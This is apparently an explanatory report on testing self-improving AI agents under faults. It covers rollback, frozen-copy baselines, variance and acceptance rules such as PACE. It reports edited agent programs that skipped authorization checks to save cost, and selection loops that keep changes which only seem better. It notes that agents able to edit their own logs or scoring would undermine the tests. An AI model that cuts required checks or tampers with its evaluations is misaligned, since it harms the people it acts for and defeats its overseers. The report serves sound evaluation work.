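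Founder fallback works only if the founder still obeys the current rules. Validated rollback is more general because it can run any earlier program that passes the current tests. Having passed the old tests is not enough. When the new dependency appeared in the 72 histories, the most recent program to have passed the old tests was unsafe in 20 and wrong in some other way in 15. A system that automatically restored the last approved version would have run a faulty program in nearly half of the histories.

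Sometimes no earlier program passes. In 24 further histories, the experimenters began requiring a receipt, which made every existing program invalid, including the founder. The only safe choice was to pause until the editor produced a version that passed, which took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other. The keep rule reached the same 24 correct programs but ran an unsafe one for a generation along the way. A pause prevents violations but completes no work, so the report should show it as lost performance.

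None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback covers only the effects it was designed to undo, and recommends authorization or spending limits for actions with serious consequences. If an agent makes an unauthorized payment and then rolls back its program, the rollback stops further violations but does not recover the money. For false entries in memory, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how complete a rollback is across everything investigators have found that derives from the unsafe state.

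### What safety costs

Safe methods would be of little use if they gave up most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of it they kept in 288 histories of 12 generations each, with Devstral, GLM and Qwen as editors. The founders already did all the permitted work, so the only possible improvement was a lower cost.

| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Cost saved compared with the founder |
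|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program, keep rule | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder, keep rule | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorized actions as they occur | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| All tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The methods in the first two rows used half the tests for three generations and all of them afterward. The first method saved the most, but partly by skipping necessary checks or work. Blocking unauthorized actions eliminated violations but left 35 programs not fully correct. Only the last two methods ended every history with a fully correct program, and they still saved more than 43%.

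These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each new version serves only one batch before the next replaces it, testing it costs more than it saves. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was 35% lower than the founder's with validated rollback and 37% lower with full testing from the start.

### How far the results apply

The experimenters announced each new dependency together with its tests, so detection was immediate and the study measures only what happens afterward. A real service may change its rules without notice, and Cao, Deng and Kersting found that the checks an agent writes for itself can miss most such changes. Violations would then also build up before the agent detected the change.

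The methods also relied on each founder being correct at the start, the rules being written down, and the validator applying them correctly. Many real agents have no version that anyone has shown to be correct, so their only safe fallback is to pause.

All the main results come from authorization tasks that the researchers designed, where a program can save money by checking less often. In a smaller experiment, GPT and GLM revised the notes and the selection of past messages given to customer-service agents. The researchers then had a simulated customer withdraw consent and counted how often the agents still proposed the unauthorized change. With the method that kept editing the current version for efficiency, the agents proposed it in 16 of 168 cases before the revisions and 14 of 168 after six generations, so self-improvement did not make them measurably less safe.

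No editor was safest in every test. GPT produced almost all the unsafe programs under the new dependencies but none in its 66 histories with unchanged rules, while Qwen did the reverse. In another test, built on the policy engine Casbin, relying on old scores led to unsafe programs by Sonnet being kept. A tester cannot assume that an editor that produced no unsafe programs on one kind of task will be safe on another.

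The independent tests found failures that even the refreshed scores missed. One program stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, and the program then treated its old decision about request B as up to date. It had passed every original test because none of them interleaved two requests in that way. The independent tests should stay hidden from the editor, because a test that guides the editor's revisions no longer provides independent evidence.

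Neither the editors nor the gate changed in these experiments, so the results cannot show whether a system that rewrites its own editor would become better at repairs or at passing tests.

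## Choosing what to compare a self-improving agent with

When the permission rules changed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the frozen founders stayed correct, which showed that optimization had caused the failures. The founder was the right comparison for identifying that cause, but it is a poor one for measuring how well an agent responds to a fault, because the agent may differ from its founder in many other ways by the time the fault arrives.

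### What each comparison shows

Four comparisons cover most of what a tester needs to know.

| Compare the updating agent under the fault with | The difference includes |
|---|---|
| The founder under the same fault | Earlier learning, later updates and extra compute |
| A frozen copy under the same fault | Later updates and extra compute |
| A frozen copy with the same compute | Later updates |
| The updating agent without the fault | The harm the fault did despite the agent's response |

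A frozen copy can read its memory and retry within a task, but nothing it writes is kept after the task ends. To make one, the tester saves the agent's memory, code and weights and the state of the environment just before the fault. Every copy then starts from this saved state and works through the same tasks in the same order.

Suppose the founder completes 50% of its tasks under a fault, a frozen copy completes 62%, a frozen copy with extra compute completes 67%, and the updating agent completes 70%. Of the 20-point gap between the founder and the updating agent, 12 points come from what the agent had learned before the fault began, five from the extra compute, and three from the lasting updates. A test with the founder as its only baseline would show only the 20-point gap, which could be mistaken for the benefit of responding well to the fault.

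Even the last three points may have little to do with the fault, because the agent keeps learning ordinary lessons during the test. Measuring the effect of this learning requires runs without the fault.

### Separating ordinary learning from the response to the fault

In the same example, the tester runs the updating agent and the frozen copy both with and without the fault.

| | Without the fault | With the fault | Loss |
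|---|---|---|---|
| Updating agent | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Frozen copy | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Advantage of updating | 0.04 | 0.08 | |

Under the fault, the updating agent is ahead by 0.08. But it would have been ahead by 0.04 anyway, so the extra benefit under the fault is

(0.70 − 0.62) − (0.84 − 0.80) = 0.04.

This calculation assumes that ordinary learning contributes as much during the fault as without it. If the fault leaves the agent with fewer successes to learn from, ordinary learning contributes less than 0.04 and the response to the fault contributes more than calculated.

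The extra 0.04 may also come from compute. Suppose the frozen copy gets as much compute in each condition as the updating agent used there, and scores 0.81 without the fault and 0.67 with it. The updating agent is then ahead by 0.03 in both conditions. Its lasting updates are equally useful with and without the fault, and the extra 0.04 comes entirely from the additional compute.

The result also depends on whether the benefit of updating is measured in percentage points or as the share of failures avoided. Updating reduces the failure rate from 20% to 16% without the fault and from 38% to 30% with it. The reduction is 4 percentage points larger with the fault, but updating avoids about a fifth of failures in both cases. It is best to choose the scale before the test and publish all four scores, especially since noise between runs can easily produce a difference of 4 percentage points.

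### How the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments separated sources of improvement

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) injected no faults, but its baselines show how to find out where an improvement comes from. The system starts with one coding agent that rewrites its own code, and it keeps an archive of the resulting versions. Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

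One baseline used the initial agent to make every edit, while the agents it edited continued to change. It improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off. A second baseline had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad edit made later improvements harder. The full system did better than both.

In the baseline with a fixed editor, the agent doing the tasks still changes, so this is not a fixed baseline in the sense used here. It tests whether better agents also become better editors. *SelfSearch* (2026) later used the same kind of control on SWE-bench Verified and found a modest effect. Fixing the editor lowered the average success rate by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model, though in one of the GPT lineages the fixed editor did slightly better. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines how much such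 results vary between runs.

*Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, also includes a version with a fixed editor. It adds the original Darwin Gödel Machine as a second baseline. That system follows a fixed, human-written procedure for choosing what to improve, so the comparison tests whether an agent can devise a better procedure than its designers did.

Neither of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two main baselines isolates the effect of extra compute on a task. Some of its evolved agents made several attempts at each problem and had another model choose the best. The starting agent might have closed part of the gap with these agents if it had been allowed the same number of attempts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends a fixed budget for improvement and a full breakdown of costs. It also suggests replacing only the updated part of the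 agent while keeping the environment the same, which would show whether a new memory or a new tool had produced the gain.

Choosing the best of many versions can also exaggerate the improvement. The 38% on Polyglot came from a subset of 50 tasks, and the same agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark. The founder scored about the same on both, with 14.0% on the subset and 14.2% on the full benchmark. The selected agent probably benefited from some luck on the subset and from edits that suited those tasks. A tester should therefore score the selected version again on new tasks before comparing it with anything else.

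The agents in this system could rewrite their own code but not the archive or the rule for choosing which agent to modify next. In any test of a self-improving agent, the agent must not be able to edit the logs or the scoring.

### When the winner depends on the measure

Suppose a fault lowers a strong agent's success rate from 0.90 to 0.63 and a weak agent's from 0.60 to 0.48. The weak agent keeps more of its original performance (80% compared with 70%) and loses less in absolute terms (0.12 compared with 0.27). But the strong agent still completes 15 more tasks per hundred under the fault, so it is the better choice for anyone who has to rely on one of them.

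The share of performance an agent keeps under a fault is useful for measuring how sensitive it is to that fault. It is a poor way to choose between agents, because an agent can raise its share by doing worse when there is no fault. Reports should give the scores with and without the fault next to any such ratio.

This problem has come up before in tests of how agents cope with novelty, meaning a sudden change in how their environment works. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of small grid worlds whose rules the tester can change partway through training. It defined resilience as the agent's score after the change, before it has adapted, minus the score of an agent that acts at random. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which describes the same software, instead defines resilience as the drop from the agent's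 own best score before the change.

The two definitions rank the strong and weak agents in opposite orders. If a random agent scores zero and neither agent has adapted yet, the strong agent has a resilience of 0.63 and the weak agent 0.48 under the 2022 definition. Under the 2025 definition, the values are 0.27 and 0.12, but a higher value means a larger drop, so the weak agent is more resilient. If a report gives no formula, "resilience" could refer to either definition.

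Balloch and colleagues illustrated their measures with an agent that learned by trial and error to open a door with one of two keys. After 500,000 steps, the door required the other key. A random agent scored zero on this task. The trained agent scored about 0.05 before adapting and 0.22 after one more episode, and its score levelled off at 0.8 after roughly 300,000 further steps.

The score of 0.05 is in effect the result for a frozen copy. The gap between 0.05 and 0.8 shows that nearly all of the recovery came from further learning. To find out whether the old training helped, the tester would also need to compare the agent with a new one that learned the changed task from the beginning, because an agent with old habits might take longer to learn it than one with none.

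DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a larger programme on novelty called SAIL-ON. In one of its tests, agents played Monopoly and the evaluators changed the game without warning. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives one of the measures, the agent's win rate after the change divided by a baseline agent's win rate before it. This ratio doesn't account for whether the change made the game easier or harder. If both rates are 65%, the ratio is 1, which suggests that the agent coped perfectly. But the agent has fallen behind if the game is now easier and the baseline would win 75%, and it has done very well if the baseline would now win only 40%.

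*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes a later Monopoly evaluation and reports the agent's ratio both before and after the change, which shows how far ahead the agent was at the start. However, both ratios use the same baseline win rate of 65%, so they still do not show how the change would have affected the baseline.

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* includes a measure that compares both agents after the change:

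agent's score ÷ (agent's score + baseline's score).

A value of 0.5 is a tie. In the four-cell example, the updating agent gets 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.62) = 0.53 with the fault and 0.51 without it. Part of its small lead therefore existed without the fault and isn't evidence of successful adaptation. The tester should calculate the measure in both conditions.

The result also depends on the period the comparison covers. SAIL-ON repeats the comparison for the last 100 samples of each test, and *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics tasks, reports both the pass rate on the final tasks and the average over the whole period after the change. An agent that adapts slowly but completely can still have a high final pass rate, but its average will be lower than if it had adapted early.

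### When the agent no longer reaches the faulty tool

An updating agent may change its code to call the faulty tool less often. Suppose a tester injects a fault into one tool and gives the same 100 tasks to the updating agent and its frozen copy. The frozen copy calls the tool in every task and completes 60 of them. The updating agent writes a shortcut that avoids the tool in 60 tasks, and it completes 54 of those. It calls the tool in the other 40 and completes 20.

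Over all injected runs, the updating agent completes 74 tasks and the frozen copy completes 60. If the tester counts only runs in which the fault was activated, the frozen copy does better, completing 60% of them compared with the updating agent's 50%. But the 40 tasks for which the updating agent still needs the tool may be the hardest. If the frozen copy completes only 16 of those 40, compared with the updating agent's 20, the updating agent also handles the fault better.

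Counting all runs can favour the updating agent, because it gets credit even when it avoids the fault by accident. If only runs in which the fault was activated are counted, the agent can be penalised for avoiding the fault on purpose. Evaluators can address both problems by reporting both figures, along with the results on tasks where both agents met the fault. The updating agent's runs without the fault help to show why it avoided the fault. If the shortcut it used to do so also appears in those runs, the shortcut was probably not a response to the fault.

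Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) showed in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that unequal exposure can make comparisons badly misleading. They studied programs with added protection against random changes to single bits of memory. Researchers often compare such programs by fault coverage, the share of injected faults that do not cause a failure.

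One of their examples is a tiny program that prints "Hi". It uses 16 bits of memory for eight processor cycles, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 combinations of bit and cycle at which a fault can occur. Of these, 48 cause a failure, which gives a coverage of 62.5%. If a programmer adds four instructions that do nothing, the program runs for 12 cycles and there are 192 combinations. The same 48 cause a failure, but coverage rises to 75%.

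Counting only activated faults doesn't solve this. It excludes the faults added by idle instructions, because the program never uses the memory during those cycles, but the programmer can replace the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and ignore the result. The added faults then count as activated, and coverage is again 75%.

The same thing happened in a real test program. Protection raised its coverage from 87% to 99%, but the number of failures rose more than fivefold. The protected program took about 32 times as long to run, which gave faults far more time to occur. Schirmeier and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the absolute number of failures.

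For an agent, the equivalent is the number of failures on a fixed set of tasks. An agent that makes needless calls to a faulty tool and ignores the replies would raise the share of activated faults it survives but would not complete any more tasks. Random bit flips also become more likely the longer a program runs. For agents, attaching each fault to a step of the task, as in ToolMaze, removes much of that problem.

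It also helps to include an agent that should fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests one that restarts an interrupted job from the first step without checking what it has already done. If the crash comes just after a payment, this agent should pay twice. If it pays only once, the test is probably not injecting the fault at the right moment, and a good result from the updating agent is little evidence that it can recover.

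### When one fault affects the next

A tester can save time by injecting several faults into one long run, but the first fault may change how the agent handles the second. This can happen even in systems that don't learn, such as stream-processing frameworks. *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Analysis of Fault Recovery in Stream Processing Frameworks* notes that earlier comparisons injected only one failure per run. In its own experiments with repeated failures, Flink and Spark recovered in much the same way each time, but Kafka Streams did not.

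The researchers attribute the variation mainly to which part of the system failed and how Kafka Streams then redistributed the work. Some failures also came before Kafka Streams had recovered from the previous one, so the later result reflected both failures.

They measured normal performance during the three minutes before the first failure and used it as the reference for the whole run. A self-improving agent should instead be compared with a copy that keeps updating without the fault.

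With a self-improving agent, this carry-over can help or hurt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing both with repeated faults in a continuing run and with separate runs that each start from a clean state. The difference between the two sets of results is a first estimate of the carry-over.

Suppose an agent meets one fault during tasks 1 to 20 and a different fault during tasks 21 to 40. It scores 0.75 under the second fault, while a copy that the tester resets to its original state just before task 21 scores 0.66. The gap of 0.09 combines the effect of the first fault with the effect of 20 more tasks of ordinary experience. To separate the two, the tester should also run a second copy that does the first 20 tasks without a fault and is not reset. If that copy scores 0.70 under the second fault, ordinary experience accounts for 0.04 of the gap and the first fault for 0.05.

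The tester should also reverse the order of the faults in some runs, because the second fault may be easier than the first. A reset has to restore the agent's memory, skills, code and weights, as well as any files or accounts that its tools have changed. Otherwise, a run that is meant to start clean could begin with a skill the agent saved in an earlier run.

SAIL-ON agents started fresh in each trial and learned only within it. Resetting agents prevents carry-over between trials, which makes it easier to tell which fault caused which result. But it also removes the main benefit a self-improving agent is supposed to offer, and tests without resets are closer to normal use.

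### The cost of repair sessions

Repair sessions give the updating agent extra compute, which usually makes it look better, just as standby machines can raise a server's score.

Suppose an agent uses 200 model calls on a repair and then does 50 tasks with the repaired program. To match those calls, the frozen copy should get four extra calls per task, which it can use for checks or further attempts. If the agent does 500 tasks with the repaired program, the frozen copy should get only 0.4 extra calls per task. The longer the agent uses a lasting repair, the more tasks the repair calls are spread over, so the report should state the number of tasks.

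*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the budget for improvement from the budget for doing tasks. The improvement budget covers acquiring information, searching for a better version and validating it. The amount used can differ even when the number of edits is the same. When Zhang and colleagues compared old scores with refreshed ones, both versions of the system could make 60 edits, but refreshing the scores required additional test runs.

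Cao and colleagues gave every repair session a fixed budget of tool calls. This limit makes repairs by different agents comparable, but an agent that gets a session still has an advantage over a frozen copy that doesn't.

### When an agent knows the fault catalogue

Developers who know which faults a test contains can build an agent that handles those faults and few others, which makes the agent look better than it is. The same can happen by accident when the people who write the faults also work on the system. In Cao and colleagues' Seaquest experiment, the programs' own checks missed 39% of the failures caused by changes the researchers wrote themselves, and 59% of those caused by changes written in isolated sessions without access to the programs. The two sets also contained different kinds of change, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap.

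The 2023 Monopoly evaluation guarded against this by having an outside team run the tests. The team kept the novelties secret from the agent's developers, who kept the agent's design secret from the team. The team introduced more than 20 novelties for each of three types, so knowing about a few examples would not have helped much.

A self-improving agent can also learn the catalogue during the test, even if its developers never see it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments suggest checking for this by testing the agent on a benchmark it did not evolve on. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the founder. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the founder. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to a new benchmark, though much more from SWE-bench to Polyglot than from Polyglot to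 SWE-bench.

A fault test can use the same design. The agent learns from one family of faults, such as timeouts and refused requests, and then faces another, such as changed defaults or plausible wrong values. The frozen copy faces both families too, because the second family may be harder. If the updating agent beats its frozen copy only on the familiar family, it has learned to handle those particular faults.

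## Variance, task order and repeated testing

In the previous section's examples, the updating agent led its frozen copy by 3 to 8 percentage points. A single run of each agent could produce such a lead by chance, because even agents that never change get different scores from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 fixed configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

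On one task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One run then looked for the code in a single file, while the other searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. A chance difference like this affects one task if the agent is fixed, but a self-improving agent may save a lesson from it and start later tasks with a different memory.

### How one lucky answer spreads

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* describes an agent that had to look up routes on a map website. When the site failed to load, the agent estimated travel times from the straight-line distance. Asked whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour, it correctly answered yes, so it got full credit and saved the estimation method in its memory.

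The earlier this method entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved it in later tasks. The timing was largely chance, so runs with the same tasks ended up with different habits. The unreliable website was not an injected fault, but it is the kind a tester might inject. A tester who did only one run could find either a lasting bad habit or no harm.

### Counting runs instead of tasks

Suppose a fault leads the agent to save a bad workaround in half of all runs. It succeeds at 60% of later tasks in those runs and 80% in the others. A tester runs the agent four times, with 100 tasks in each run, and wants to know how precise the average success rate is.

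If all 400 results were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points. It is actually 5.5, because the tester has only four observations of whether the agent saves the workaround. Making each run ten times as long would reduce the actual standard error only to 5.0, although a calculation that assumed independence would give 0.7. The independent unit is therefore a whole improvement run, from the saved starting state to the last task, and only more runs would make the average much more precise.

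Scoring one finished agent several times shows how noisy the scoring is, but not whether another run of the self-improvement process would have produced an equally good agent. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% evaluated two or more reruns of the full process.

### Does memory make the results more variable?

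*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* tested a GPT-5-mini agent with two memory methods and without memory, with three full runs in each setting. Agent Workflow Memory saves short workflows from successful tasks and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures, and retrieves only the most relevant memories for each task. The agent was tested on three sets of web-browsing tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910) and SCUBA (267), which uses customer-management software.

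The tasks fall into 12 domains, which gives 24 comparisons with the agent without memory. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because three runs give a very poor estimate of variance. If memory had no effect and the scores were normally distributed, chance alone would raise the measured standard deviation in about 12 of 24 comparisons, and by more than 50% in about seven of them. Both methods are also compared with the same baseline runs, so a baseline that happens to vary little can make both look more variable.

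This probably happened with SCUBA's administrator tasks, which had the largest increase. The standard deviation there rose from 0.3 points without memory to 1.6 with ReasoningBank and 2.1 with Agent Workflow Memory. But about a quarter of these tasks had mixed results across the three baseline runs, which should by itself give the run scores a standard deviation of roughly 2 points. The baseline's 0.3 was therefore probably low by chance.

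In further experiments with six runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank's standard deviation was still higher than the baseline's in five of six domains. With other models, it was higher in seven of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, or half of the total. So there is some evidence that memory adds variance with GPT-5-mini, but none with the other two models. Within a single domain, the best and worst of three runs differed by up to 13 points, so a single run is unreliable whether or not memory causes the variation.

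### A gain that could be chance

In its usual task order, ReasoningBank raised the average WebArena score from 54.8% to 56.3%. With three runs per condition, the p-value was 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise 23% of the time if memory had no effect. Three more runs per condition lowered it to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The earlier ReasoningBank paper reported a much larger gain, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini-2.5-Pro. The newer agent scored 55.3% on a subset of the same size without memory. If the researchers had used the old baseline, they would have credited memory with a gain that came from a newer model and better software. A tester should therefore rerun the baseline with the same model and software as the self-improving agent.

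### Task order

Benchmarks often list their easier tasks first. In two of the three task sequences the researchers plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. The usual order therefore lets a self-improving agent collect successes before it reaches the hard tasks.

The researchers also tried two random task orders. On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory did slightly worse. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank still beat the agent without memory by 1.1 and 1.5 points, so shuffling doesn't always turn a gain into a loss.

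Some of the loss came from memories that did not suit the environment. For instance, the agent repeatedly saved advice about calling APIs, although it could only use a browser. When the step that writes the memories also received the scoring rules, the website's error messages and clearer instructions, ReasoningBank's score in the first random order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, which is still below the score without memory.

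Two random orders are too few to show how much results vary between orders. The published scores without memory also seem to come only from the usual order. If some tasks leave changes on the websites, the order could affect even an agent without memory, so it is safer to run that baseline in every order too.

Tasks get harder in the usual order, so if the fault starts at task 150 and the tester compares success before and after, much of the drop will come from the harder tasks. Comparing against a run in the same order without the fault solves this problem. But the tester still needs several orders, because an agent that encounters the fault after many easy successes has different memories from one that encounters it after many failures, and may recover differently. The Salesforce researchers injected no faults in these experiments, so their results cannot show how large that difference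 would be.

### Keeping every change that scores better

Chance also affects which changes a self-improving agent keeps. Many systems test a proposed change on a small set of tasks and keep it if the score goes up.

Suppose a change is useless, and the old and new versions get different results on eight of 40 tasks. Each version is equally likely to win each of those eight, so the new one scores higher 36% of the time. If the agent tries 20 such changes, each on fresh tasks, and keeps those that score higher, it will keep about seven on average.

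Most systems reuse the same tasks, which makes the score misleading. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had models rewrite their own instructions and tested every final version on 600 tasks not used to choose changes. When the system chose changes using 16 tasks, its final score on those tasks was 13 to 20 points higher than on the 600. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

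In a fault test, an agent that tries ten repairs and keeps the best-scoring one may seem to have recovered when it has not, so the chosen repair also needs scoring on new tasks.

### How PACE decides whether to keep a change

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposed a stricter rule that needs no training. The rule compares the current version with the candidate, which includes the proposed change.

1. Run both versions on the same task.
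2. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task. Only disagreements count.
3. Start with evidence of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 each time only the candidate succeeds, and by 0.5 each time only the current version succeeds.
4. Keep the candidate as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of keeping a change that is no better. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.
5. If the tasks run out first, reject the candidate.

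The evidence works like money in a betting game. The candidate's backer starts with one unit and stakes half of the current amount on each disagreement, so a win multiplies the amount by 1.5 and a loss halves it. Eight straight wins are enough, bringing the evidence to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. With two losses, the candidate needs 11 wins, since 1.5¹¹ × 0.5² = 21.6 and ten wins would give only 14.4.

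If the candidate is no better, it has at most a 50% chance of winning each disagreement. The average factor is then at most (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1, so on average the evidence doesn't grow. Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the evidence after every task and stop early. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result would raise the risk of error.

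The fixed stake makes small improvements hard to detect. A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is better than the current version, but its evidence tends to shrink by about 3% per disagreement (1.5^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 = 0.97). The evidence tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. A smaller stake would make small improvements easier to detect, but large ones would take longer to pass.

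### What PACE achieved

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school math problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. In one experiment, the instructions began with a harmful sentence, which closely resembles an injected fault. An edit could repair the fault by removing the sentence.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the simple rule and PACE both gained 57 points. The simple rule kept 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. PACE kept exactly one change per run, the repair. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and the simple rule 54, but the simple rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE in both cases. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early, and it used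 about 18% fewer evaluations than the simple rule.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available. The simple rule still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no improvement, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points. PACE kept fewer than one change per run, and scores stayed within about a point of where they started.

PACE can also reject part of a real repair. When the harmful sentence was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 and the simple rule 18. A repair for a severe fault should pass quickly because it wins nearly every disagreement, but one that restores only a few points may never pass, and the agent then continues to lose those points.

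### The limits of the guarantee

PACE limits the risk of keeping a useless candidate in each test, but not over the whole sequence of tests. If an agent tests 100 useless candidates at α = 0.05, it may keep up to five on average. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the agent first picks the best of several candidates or reuses tasks. The experiments with PACE reused the same 40 tasks.

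To limit the risk over a whole sequence, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make each test stricter than the last. If δ is the accepted risk of ever keeping a change that is no better, test number k uses

α_k = δ ÷ [k(k + 1)].

The sum of these values never exceeds δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 40 for the first test and 2,200 for the tenth. A candidate in the tenth test would need 19 straight wins at PACE's stakes, instead of eight.

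In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a rule with the same α for every candidate kept at least one useless or harmful change in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, depending on the setting. The shrinking budget lowered this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But the agents finished with worse performance in all four settings, because the stricter tests also rejected real improvements. Nearly all of the additional bad changes they rejected had no effect, so rejecting them did little to help performance.

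Stricter rules did not help in Hu and Tang's full runs either. Their main study compared the simple rule with three others, but not with PACE, over eight runs per setting. None of the three did better than the simple rule on the 600 separate tasks. On question classification with 16 selection tasks, a strict paired test missed 7.4 points of improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. The simple rule also did little harm where an earlier, smaller experiment had suggested a loss. Strict acceptance rules reliably reduce needless changes, but there is only weak evidence that they produce better agents.

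### A procedure for reporting results

The tester also runs many comparisons. A study with five types of fault and four measures has 20, and if no real differences exist, independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The tester should choose the main comparison and the recovery threshold before the first run, and correct the other comparisons for multiple testing. Hu and Tang used Holm's method, which for 20 comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, the next below 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on. They also wrote down their plan in advance and listed every departure from it. Cao and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance.

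The number of runs needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the 5% significance level. The number grows with the square of the standard deviation, so if self-improvement doubles the standard deviation to 3 points, the same test needs about 36 runs per agent. At that standard deviation, six runs per agent are enough to detect a 5-point difference. Estimating how much more updating helps under a fault than without one takes about twice as many runs of each kind, because it subtracts one noisy difference from another.

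Pairing the updating agent with a frozen copy can reduce the number of runs needed. Both get the same tasks in the same order, the same fault starting at the same task, and the same random seeds. They run in separate copies of the environment so that neither can affect the other's files. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes such a design for comparing an agent's current and proposed versions, although its own results come from single runs. Shared seeds do not make two runs identical, since agents vary even at temperature zero, but pairing still removes differences in task order and fault timing.

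Each pair should have a different task order. Suppose a tester runs both agents in eight task orders, once with each of six faults and once with none. That takes 8 × 7 × 2 = 112 runs. One run through WebArena cost the Salesforce researchers about $25 with GPT-5-mini, so a test of this size would cost roughly $2,800, plus a little more for writing and reading memories.

To calculate a confidence interval, the tester resamples whole runs and whole faults:

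1. Draw eight orders at random from the eight in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Draw six faults from the six in the same way.
3. Average the difference between the two agents over the drawn combinations, with all the tasks in each run kept together.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling faults matters because a few of them can dominate the results, as they did in Cao and colleagues' repair test. If the advantage of updating comes from one fault, some draws will leave that fault out and others will include it several times, so the interval will be wide. The method also needs enough runs to draw from, since three runs allow only ten different selections, which is too few for a useful interval.

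The tester should publish the result of every run. An average of 70% could come from eight runs near 70%, or from four at 80% and four that fell to 60% because the agent saved a bad workaround.
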